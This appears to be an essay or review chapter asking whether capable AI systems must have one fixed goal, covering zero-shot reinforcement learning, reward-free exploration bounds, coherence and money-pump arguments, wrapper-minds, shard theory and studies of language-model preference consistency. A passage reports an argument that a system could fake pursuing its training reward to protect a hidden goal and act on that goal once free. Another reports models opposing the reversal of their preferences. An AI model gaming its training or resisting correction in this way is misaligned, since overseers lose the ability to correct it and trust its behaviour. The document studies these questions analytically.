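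The method struggles with more complicated bodies. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a system called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 23 moving parts. They explain that when the data cover too few situations, the basic method tends to produce only a few policies, which are little use for the tasks people care about. They therefore also trained the policies to resemble motion-capture recordings of people. Meta Motivo could then copy movements, reach poses and pursue new rewards, and it was "competitive" with methods trained for each task. The recordings steered the system toward movements people were likely to want, without specifying a goal.

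*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that some such favouritism is unavoidable. To serve every reward perfectly, d must be at least the number of situations multiplied by the number of actions. That is 40 on the van's map if the van has four possible moves, and infinite if positions vary continuously. With a smaller d, the system's forecasts can be wrong by any amount for at least one reward. The paper also proposes a simpler method, which learns where one fixed policy leads and then improves on that policy once for each new reward. This method beat the original by 24% on average in ten test domains, although it does not aim to find the best possible policy.

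A limited summary leaves something out, so it will suit some goals better than others. The same is true of *world models*, which predict how a system's surroundings will change. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that such a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its intended purpose. What a system learns can therefore be independent of any single goal and still be more useful for some goals than others.

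Researchers have found several other reasons why zero-shot systems do worse than they could:

- **Practice on the wrong goals.** *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) observes that these systems usually don't train on the performance they will be tested on, because nobody knows the test tasks in advance. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) reports an average gain of 20% from practising on goals taken from what the recordings show to be achievable, instead of choosing them uniformly at random.
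- **Poor features.** A system can learn features by predicting what will happen next, but *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) finds that these features can collapse, which makes the system perform badly on many later tasks.
- **Misreading the task.** *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) obtains substantial gains from a better way of working out z from the reward. In those cases the system already had a better policy and had failed to select it.

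Most of these systems also receive the task as a set of situations labelled with their rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot and Lefort, 2026) considers a system that has to discover the reward by trial and error. The system explores using policies it has already learned, which help it find out what its goal is as well as achieve it.

### The price of not knowing the goal

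How much longer does it take to learn enough for any goal than to learn enough for one? Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for problems with a limited number of situations, or *states*. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in each attempt, and ε the shortfall from the best possible reward that we are willing to accept. Leaving out constants and less important terms, the number of attempts needed is:

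| | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any reward, supplied afterwards | between $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ |

No method can beat the lower figure in the second row, and Jin and colleagues' method achieves the higher one. The rows differ mainly by a factor of S. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, SA is 4,000 and S²A is 4 million.

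Suppose pressing a button sends the van to one of 1,000 streets at random, and some streets are slightly more likely than others. If we know what a delivery to each street is worth, we can press the button repeatedly and average the earnings, and the number of presses we need doesn't depend on the number of streets. If we are told the values only later, we have to learn how likely each street is, because the values could follow any pattern. That takes a number of presses roughly proportional to the number of streets. If most states have a button like this, the total number of presses grows with the square of the number of states.

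Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, explain the difference by noting that a learner that knows the reward can concentrate on the parts of its surroundings that affect that reward, while one that doesn't know it has to explore everything.

The learner has to do this extra exploration only once and can then serve any number of goals, whereas learning each goal separately takes experience on the order of SA every time. So exploring for all goals at once takes less experience in total after roughly S goals, if we ignore H. Much less extra exploration is needed if the learner has to serve only a limited number of goals. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) shows that preparing for N unknown tasks multiplies the experience needed by only about the logarithm of N, which is about 7 for 1,000 tasks.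 The full factor of S returns only if the learner must be ready for every possible reward, because the number of significantly different rewards grows exponentially with S.

Later methods reduced the dependence on H, but those listed in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that work for every reward still have a term that grows with S². Wagenmaker and colleagues found that the gap disappears in a class of problems where a known set of d features describes how states behave. In the worst case, a learner in these problems needs about d² attempts whether or not it knows the reward, again ignoring H. The factor of S therefore comes from treating every state as unrelated to the others. Most real surroundings have some structure. For example, a driver who has learned how one roundabout works can use that knowledge at the next.

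Jin and colleagues' method, which explores without a goal from outside, also uses temporary goals. For each state, it sets a reward for reaching that state and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on that reward. It then follows policies picked at random from those it has learned and records where each action leads.

### What a general agent must have learned

Goals don't have to come first, but a system that can achieve enough different goals must know a good deal about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their proof assumes an agent with a goal-conditioned policy in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, it doesn't choose between them at random, and their effects have fixed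 probabilities.

The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and either-or combinations of such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can ask such an agent what it would do can work out the environment's probabilities:

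$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ is the estimate of P from the agent's choices. The gap between P̂ and P shrinks as the agent handles longer sequences of subgoals and as it fails less often. For example, suppose P is one half and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If it can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, P̂ is within 10 percentage points of P. If it can handle 10,001, P̂ is within 1 point.

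In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose the bridge has a one-in-four chance of being open each time the van tries to cross. We give the agent a goal that involves 20 attempts. If it turns left first, it succeeds when the bridge is open at most r times. If it turns right first, it succeeds when the bridge is open more than r times. When r is 4, turning right is the better bet, with a 59% chance of success. When r is 5, turning left is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches at 5 out of 20, and we can infer that the bridge is open a quarter of the time without observing it. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, so the estimate has an error.

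Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose goals all end at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly while its behavior reveals nothing about the probabilities, since it needs to know only which action is most likely to work. This limits what follows from claim A. If each step of a system's reasoning had only an immediate aim and nothing connected the steps, the theorem would give no reason to expect the system to have a world model.

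*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. It also shows that far fewer goals are enough, since each needs only two alternatives. One odd consequence is that an agent with a limited view can achieve a goal without knowing it.

These results show that the information is present in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues say. They also don't show that the agent has a goal of its own, because the goal is an input, and the theorem doesn't cover what the agent would do without one. The theorem assumes something close to claim B and concludes that the agent has knowledge, so it can't be evidence for claim C. A system that could pursue only one goal might need to know much less, unless that goal required many different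 tasks.

### Searching without the objective

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for treating learning as the search for a solution to one task, after which the learner can stop. They would prefer to study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving. They acknowledge that this makes progress harder to measure, because there is no longer a best solution to compare the agent with. They suggest that researchers consider open-ended goals, but they aren't proposing agents without goals.

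Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had already shown that pursuing an objective can be a poor way to achieve it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One search kept the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and kept the networks whose robots finished somewhere new. In the harder of the two mazes they tested, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs at finding a network that reached the exit, and the other search succeeded in 3.

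The harder maze was deceptive because dead ends brought the robot close to the exit, while the real route first led away from it. The van's map has the same problem on a small scale. A search that kept only the vans closest to D1 would get stuck against the wall at B1.

Novelty is arguably an objective too. The program scores each network for novelty and keeps the best, so it selects by results and is not a counterexample to claim A. But the exit plays no part in the score, and what counts as new changes as the search goes on. The result therefore counts against a narrower idea, that the best way to become able to do something is always to aim at it.

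Novelty search still depended on choices made with the maze in mind. Lehman and Stanley counted a robot as new if it finished in a new place. If they had rewarded new patterns of wheel movements, the search might have produced thousands of robots spinning in different ways near the start. They also had to check whether a robot had reached the exit, since the novelty score gave that position no special value.

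The forward-backward method shows most clearly what a goal adds to what a system has already learned. If nobody supplies a reward after training, the label z is a list of zeros, so every action scores zero. In the version Touati and Ollivier trained, which turns scores into probabilities, the system would then choose its actions at random. It would have learned how to reach every part of the maze, but nothing would favor one turn over another. Given a reward for reaching the exit, it could immediately head there, and it would need that reward only until it arrived.

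## Does consistent choice require one fixed goal?

A system that heads for a maze's exit only while someone rewards it for doing so has no fixed goal. Many alignment researchers nonetheless expect a highly capable AI to have one. In 2022 nostalgebraist set out what this expectation involves:

- The AI has a single terminal goal.
- Nothing that happens inside the AI ever changes that goal.
- The AI's outermost loop, the process in charge of all the others, searches for ways to achieve the goal, or at least the AI behaves as if it did.
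- This loop decides which of the AI's abilities to use, and when.

nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, calls such a system a wrapper-mind, because the goal is wrapped around everything else.

nostalgebraist points out that the outermost loop doesn't explain why the AI is good at anything. Wanting as many paperclips as possible doesn't tell you how to win at chess. The AI wins because it has a routine that searches for good chess moves. Similarly, it can plan or work out what someone is thinking because it has those abilities, which would work just as well for other goals. So why assume that there is a permanent goal on top?

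Humans are nostalgebraist's main example of intelligence without a fixed goal. People far surpass other apes at reasoning and planning, but their goals change, and they often welcome the change. Someone who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. nostalgebraist sees no reason to think that people became more capable than other apes by having a more fixed goal.

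Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the essay, described a standard answer that people do have a fixed goal, which is whatever they would want after reflecting for long enough, and that it only looks changeable because it is so complicated. But even if every person has such a goal, people have proved theorems without knowing what theirs is, so it can't be what directs their reasoning now. The human case therefore seems to show that general intelligence doesn't require a fixed goal, at least at the human level. The remaining arguments for claim C are about pressures that might grow as a system becomes more capable.

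### Money pumps

Consistency is supposed to be one such pressure. A system is *coherent* if it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of one consistent ranking of outcomes. A system that isn't coherent may be easy to exploit.

Suppose a delivery firm prefers van A to van B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A. A dealer offers to swap A for C if the firm pays £1. The firm prefers C, so it agrees. For another £1 each time, the dealer then swaps C for B and B for A. The firm preferred the van it received in every trade, but it now has its original van and £3 less. Philosophers call this a *money pump* because the dealer can keep repeating it.

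A capable system should notice that it is losing money this way. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes how people extend this reasoning to superintelligence. If we could spot such a mistake in a system much smarter than us, the system could spot it too, so we should expect it to look coherent to us except where a mistake isn't worth correcting.

The best-known theorem about coherent choice is the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among *lotteries*, which are gambles with known probabilities, and it assumes that these preferences meet four conditions:

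- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it considers exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both gambles. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

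The conclusion is that there is a utility function U such that, for any lotteries L and M,

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_x p_L(x)\,U(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x p_M(x)\,U(x)$$

The left side means the agent likes L at least as much as M, and p(x) is the probability of outcome x in each lottery. Suppose the firm gives up its circular preferences and ranks A above B above C. We can set U(A) to 1 and U(C) to 0. If the firm considers B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, U(B) is 0.7. It should therefore prefer B to a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 0.5.

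None of the four conditions refers to time, so an agent could meet them all on Monday with one ranking and on Tuesday with another. Changing its ranking may cost it money. If the firm ranks C first on Monday, B first on Tuesday and A first on Wednesday, the dealer can make the same three trades and take the same £3, even though the firm's ranking is consistent on each day. But the theorem doesn't rule out such changes, and nostalgebraist asked whether an AI's preferences must stay fixed, not whether they must be consistent.

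### Does coherence require goals at all?

The theorem assumes that an agent already has preferences about outcomes. Rohin Shah objects that an intelligent system might not have any. The robot that only twitches doesn't want a van, so the dealer has nothing to offer it, even though its twitching maximizes some utility function.

Much also depends on what we count as an outcome. If an outcome is only which van the firm ends up with and how much money it has left, the firm has wasted £3. If an outcome is the whole history of events, the firm may enjoy swapping vans and have paid a reasonable price for three swaps. Shah thinks the theorem is more informative when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a particular time, but sees no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots. People don't, since someone who keeps a promise cares about what happened earlier as well as how things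 turn out.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People often cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and others like it, as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing *dominated* options, which are worse than some available alternative in at least one way and better in none. Thornley replies that no theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent meets their conditions, not that an agent who breaks them will lose anything. That claim needs money-pump arguments, which have assumptions of their own.

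Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails. Suppose an assistant can spend Monday on a proof (A) or on a route (B), and has no preference between them. It isn't exactly indifferent, because making one of them slightly worse doesn't lead it to prefer the other. Let A− be the same proof finished an hour late. The assistant prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A− and B. If it starts with A, it might swap it for B and then swap B for A−, which is worse than A.

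The assistant can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses A−. It needs to remember what it turned down, but it doesn't need a complete ranking. It could therefore care about both proofs and routes, without any rate for trading one for the other, and still avoid being exploited in this way. One worry is that each option it turns down restricts its later choices, so after a long enough history it might behave much as if it had a complete ranking.

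Katja Grace, an AI researcher, defends a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). If a system already has some goals but pursues them inconsistently, those goals give it a reason to become more consistent, though coherence doesn't require the twitching robot to acquire goals. The delivery firm wants money and a good van, so it has a reason to give up at least one of its three preferences. A system that starts with weak and confused goals might therefore end up pursuing them more effectively.

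This seems right, and it applies to most systems anyone would want to build, because a system has to care about results at least a little to be useful. The strength of the force depends on how much the system loses by being inconsistent and how hard the inconsistency is to fix. It also pushes towards consistency rather than towards a single simple goal. A system could be perfectly coherent while ranking outcomes by both how good Monday's proof is and how short Tuesday's route is. Charlie Steiner, another reader of nostalgebraist's essay, observed that a system can be built to change its behaviour as much as we like and still be equivalent to one with some fixed goal. That is true, but a fixed goal in this sense may be little more than a description of everything the system does, and it wouldn't support the usual reasons for expecting the system to be dangerous.

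### The woman who becomes a werewolf

Changing goals can cause trouble even for an agent that is coherent at every moment. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, used this point in his reply to nostalgebraist. He argued that an AI's goals would become more stable even if they didn't start out that way, because a system with stable goals is better at steering the future.

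Bensinger imagines a woman called Alice who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice want very different things. Each can get more of what she wants by restraining or changing the other, so human-Alice will try to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or brainwash her other self. The two can also agree on a compromise goal and change themselves so that they both pursue it from then on. Each might prefer this to a future in which human-Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf-Alice keeps turning it off, so they can agree to have one lasting goal even though they disagree about which it should be.

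The same could happen to an assistant that cares only about the proof on Monday and only about the parcels on Tuesday. On Monday it would trade the van's fuel for a few more minutes of computing time, and on Tuesday it would give up almost anything to get the fuel back. It would do better at both tasks if it left the fuel alone on Monday. However, as with sharing a computer, a rule from the assistant's owner would be enough to solve this. Alice's problem is worse because both her selves control the same body and nobody else can settle the dispute.

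Minds that don't share a single goal can also compromise and act together as if they did. One reader of *wrapper-minds are the enemy* suggested that a civilisation of many humanlike minds could reach a stable agreement through bargaining and then act much like a wrapper-mind. The reader thought this would be safer than building a wrapper-mind directly, because a small mistake in the goal of one all-powerful mind could destroy everything of value, while many slightly flawed minds might still reach a tolerable bargain.

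Another argument for stability is that large achievements need actions that build on each other. A system that digs a canal on Monday and fills it in on Tuesday makes no progress. This is a good reason to expect a system that builds canals to keep the goal of building one until it has finished, but not to expect it to want the same thing afterwards.

nostalgebraist doubts that a system gets better results by optimising one thing as hard as it can. The worry is a version of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A powerful optimiser tends to find extreme options that score well on its exact measure and badly on almost any other. For this reason, engineers who train neural networks don't start one training run and accept whatever comes out. They look at the result, find that the data or the score was wrong, and try again. The training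 is certainly optimisation, but it works well only inside a process that can revise its target. Managers likewise want employees to check in with them often, not to turn the project into a formula and maximise it.

This suggests a reply to Bensinger. An AI as capable as we are would understand the danger of optimising for a slightly wrong goal. nostalgebraist asks whether you would turn yourself into a superintelligent maximiser with no guarantee that you had got the goal right. You wouldn't, and an AI with unsettled goals would face the same decision.

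Some readers weren't persuaded. One asked whether you would build such a maximiser if you had unlimited time and every guarantee you wanted. If an unsettled AI would say yes, it might eventually build one, and its guarantees would concern its own goals rather than ours. Another reader thought that an agent that understands what it wants, and the limits of that understanding, can easily avoid the extreme choices nostalgebraist describes. This reader added that having longer to pursue a goal clearly makes success more likely.

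Perhaps the two sides have different systems in mind. A system that is sure what it wants has good reason to protect its goal, but one that expects to learn more about what it wants has reason to leave the goal open, as people often do. Bensinger's argument is strongest for a system that has conflicting goals and can rewrite itself, and much weaker for an assistant whose tasks don't compete and whose owner decides what it does next.

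A system whose goals can change isn't necessarily safe or open to persuasion. In the same discussion, Donald Hobson imagined an AI that makes as many paperclips as it can until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, then switches to staples. Nobody could reason with this AI, even though its goal isn't fixed.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

If capability brings coherence, we should see it in existing models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for it by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

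They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and adjusted these numbers to fit the model's choices. To predict a choice between two outcomes, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$d=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

The normal distribution, or bell curve, converts d into the probability that the model chooses the first outcome. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, d is 1, and the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

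The fit improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences like the delivery firm's. Random choices would form a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the probability of a circle was below 1%. The values larger models placed on gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

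*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, but the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and how the models behave.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a ranking to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If you would rather protect a forest than build a museum, you should still choose the forest when it would be protected more thoroughly. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making 100 "ladders" of seven rungs. They compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model's chance of choosing a rung over a given statement should never fall as the rungs go up.

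On average, the 16 model configurations passed this test for only 59.5% of the sequences. When the models compared two rungs directly, they chose the higher one 97% of the time, so they had little trouble telling which was better. The test is strict, because a single small dip fails a whole sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. Even so, the best result was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on.

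Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle model did best:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Sequences passed without reasoning | Sequences passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three, though it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models were much more consistent about life and species than about religion or personal freedom, perhaps because people disagree more about those two subjects in the text that models learn from. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found even less consistency when models faced difficult trade-offs. Of 48 combinations of a model and a type of trade-off, only 5 showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable preferences.

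These results support a modest version of Mazeika and colleagues' claim. Models have preferences that a ranking describes fairly well, but their choices sometimes don't fit the ranking when researchers vary the options, and making the models larger isn't enough to fix this.

### Do longer tasks make errors less consistent?

A model might fail because it is consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or because it does something different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They split the error into two parts:

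$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose a drive takes 60 minutes. A planner that always predicts 70 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. One that predicts 50 half the time and 70 the other half is right on average but has a variance of 100, so its error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula that works with probabilities.

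They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the *same* question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

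Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They take this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

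RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion doesn't follow from the measure. A planner that predicts 59 minutes half the time and 61 the other half, when the correct answer is 60, is almost perfect, but its error-incoherence is still 1. A superintelligence could likewise score very high because it hardly ever made a mistake. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score 0. RobertM also argues that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability and so isn't evidence about wrong goals.

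One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one does. If so, the result might reflect the questions more than the models.

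Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts. This helps explain how both their findings and those of Mazeika and colleagues can be right. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each question before fitting a ranking, which removes much of the variation Hägele and colleagues were trying to measure. The questions they asked also needed only a one-letter answer, while a programming task can go wrong at any of dozens of steps. Someone can have consistent preferences and still act on them unreliably, like a chess player who always wants to win, and always prefers a draw to a loss, but blunders in a different way each game.

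Neither study tests whether a model has a single goal in every context. A ranking of 500 outcomes can combine any number of separate concerns, and Hägele and colleagues supplied the right answer for each task. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing whether goals stay fixed. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to reversing preferences they held strongly. As the researchers say, this doesn't show that the models would actively resist such a change. The models only chose between descriptions, and nobody was trying to retrain them.

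## Does training on varied tasks produce one goal or many?

An AI doesn't need one fixed goal to choose consistently, but training might give it one anyway. Suppose a developer trains an AI assistant on thousands of kinds of task, from proofs to delivery routes, and rewards it whenever it does well. The tasks have little in common except the reward. The assistant might therefore learn to pursue whatever the reward measures, in every context, because any other goal would lead it to do worse on some of the tasks.

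Thane Ruthenis makes this case in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022), which answers nostalgebraist and other critics of the idea that advanced AIs would be wrapper-minds. The post and its author's replies to readers add up to the following argument, where R is the result that training rewards:

1. Training adjusts a system whenever the system falls short on R.
2. If the tasks are varied enough, no stock of heuristics that fits in the system's memory can cover them all.
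3. So a system that does well must be able to make new heuristics when it meets an unfamiliar task.
4. If it makes heuristics that aim at something other than R, it will lose reward on some task, and training will correct the aim.
5. Training therefore pushes the system towards pursuing R in every context, and away from every other goal.

If a system is trained to win boat races with the same boat on the same lake, it can learn when to turn and doesn't need to represent winning at all. Ruthenis suggests changing the task, so that the system has to race in space, design the fastest boat, or coach the best pilot. Because only winning stays the same across these tasks, the system has to work out what winning requires each time. A habit of turning left at the buoy wouldn't help it coach a pilot.

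In the last step, Ruthenis also argues that scarcity makes other goals disappear. Suppose the system likes winning races but also likes steering in decorative loops. It can make a loop and still win an easy race, but in a close race the loop makes it lose the reward, and training weakens whatever produced the loop. After enough close races, little of its liking for loops should be left.

Ruthenis doesn't expect real training to produce a perfect example of such a mind. Tasks are never varied enough, and the goal that a system learns will probably only resemble R. But on this view, the conditions that would make a system generally intelligent (variety, difficulty and a reward for inventive solutions) also push it towards a single goal, so general intelligence and a single goal should tend to develop together.

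### What the reward can't see

One reader pointed out to Ruthenis that a system that wants something other than R can score just as well. Suppose it wants X, which usually goes along with R, and understands that training will change it if it scores badly. It will then pursue R during training to protect X. Ruthenis replied that such a system behaves almost exactly like one that wants R, and that more varied training leaves fewer situations in which it would stop pretending. The reader answered that it would still do everything it could to get X once it was free to. They are arguing about which goal the system has, and a system that wants X in every context has a fixed goal just as much as one that wants R.

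The same reader suspected that the argument was true by definition. If a trained system doesn't pursue R, a defender can always say that the tasks weren't varied enough. The claim would then be that training a system hard enough to make it pursue R makes it pursue R. Ruthenis accepted that the original framing was poor and replaced it with the condition about memory in the second step. This helps because we could check whether a stock of heuristics fits in a system's memory without knowing what the system pursues.

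Variety also doesn't guarantee that training corrects every other aim, because training can reward only what the system does. Another reader imagined an R that heavily rewards taking drugs. A system that never tries drugs never receives that reward, so training doesn't push it towards them. In a more ordinary case, a network that has bad luck on the left-hand road early in training may always turn right afterwards and never learn that the left-hand road was better. To rule this out, the system would have to try every rewarding course of action repeatedly, which is a far stronger condition than practising on many tasks.

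*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the point to motives, since the reward can select only among motives that the model tries acting on. The research group Geodesic describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, in which a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect what the training strengthens. Two models could therefore train on the same varied tasks with the same reward and end up with different goals.

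### Who gets to use the planner

Even if a system needs a part that makes new heuristics, that part might serve many different motives. Human planning seems to work this way. It evolved because it helped our ancestors leave descendants, but people use it to plan meals, holidays and careers. Ruthenis's main critic proposed a test for whether an animal has the single goal of leaving descendants or several separate motives. Suppose the animal learned that it could clone itself. It would be overjoyed if it wanted descendants, but would carry on as before if it wanted food, rest and mates.

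The critic also thought that a planner tied to one goal would work worse. Once a system has decided to build a fast boat to win a race, it needs to plan the hull and engine, and keeping the race in view only gets in the way. Varied tasks call for almost every kind of subgoal, so the natural design is a planner that can be given any goal by another part of the system.

Ruthenis agreed that the planner could be this flexible, but argued that the reward would still determine what the system learns to use it for. If the system uses the planner to look for ways to win in one race and for more artful loops in another, only the first use earns a reward. Over many races, training would produce a very general planner that the system uses only for winning. The preference for loops might survive for a while, but the system would never get better at them. If anything, its loops would get shorter, because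 short loops lose less time.

The critic replied that a system can also learn from its own successes and failures. A baby who reaches for a bottle and misses will aim better next time because it saw where its hand went. A system that learns this way could get better at loops without any reward for them. Ruthenis thought the disagreement depended on this point, because if systems can easily learn to improve, within a single task, at things the reward doesn't favour, there is no strong pressure towards one goal.

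Language models have since made the critic's view more plausible. They get much of their general ability from predicting text, before any reinforcement learning, and they can improve at an unfamiliar task while they work on it, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. In such a model the planner, or whatever does its job, exists before the reward is introduced, so it can't have developed only by serving R. Part of Ruthenis's argument survives, because reinforcement learning can still teach the model what to use its abilities for.

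The two also disagreed about what it means to pursue winning in every game. Ruthenis thought that a system able to win at completely new games must contain some general representation of winning, from which it derives a goal for each game. The critic thought it might only recognise cues. For example, if everyone has a gun and is either red or blue, the system might try shooting at the other team because that worked in similar games, without having any wider goal. We could test this by telling the system, in such a game, that the winner is whoever stands still for 30 seconds. It should stand still if its goal is to win, but keep firing if its goal is only to shoot the other team.

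### Many values, each with its own trigger

The critics in that discussion mostly had *shard theory* in mind, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022 to explain how people, and perhaps AIs, acquire values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where training reinforced it. On this view, training gives a system many values, and its surroundings determine which are active.

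In Pope's version, the values negotiate when they conflict or when the system enters a new domain. Suppose training has given the assistant a concern for rigour, triggered by mathematics, and a concern for speed, triggered by deliveries. Someone then asks it to prove, before the van leaves in ten minutes, that a route is the shortest possible. The request triggers both concerns, and the assistant can't fully satisfy either. It might settle on a quick proof that no other route is more than 5% shorter. If this works, it may do the same the next time it meets a mathematical problem with a deadline, so that the compromise becomes part of its character.

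Ruthenis accepts that shards are a real stage in a system's development, but doubts that a system trained on varied enough tasks would stay there. If the shards together always favour R, the system acts like one with a single goal. If they don't, it will sometimes score worse than a system that pursues R directly, and training will keep adjusting it. One reader objected that a set of shards could do well on every task the system trains on, leaving training nothing to correct. Even if a better arrangement exists, a series of small adjustments may not lead to it.

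Another reason to expect shards to last is that following a habit takes far less computation than working out the consequences of every action. Ruthenis answered that a system can do both, as people do. Someone who decides to make coffee doesn't plan each movement of their hands. Ruthenis also thinks that people can act for a time as if they had one goal, such as making their first million, but that most don't choose to and many would dislike it.

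The alignment researcher Richard Ngo has suggested amending shard theory so that the parts can form a hierarchy, with more goal-directed levels on top. In the assistant, the goal of finishing whatever the user asked for might sit above the concerns for rigour and speed and determine how much weight each gets. If the top level has only one such goal and it never changes, the system is close to what Ruthenis predicts. But the top level can also have several goals, or a different goal at work than in conversation.

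### Turning a model against its users

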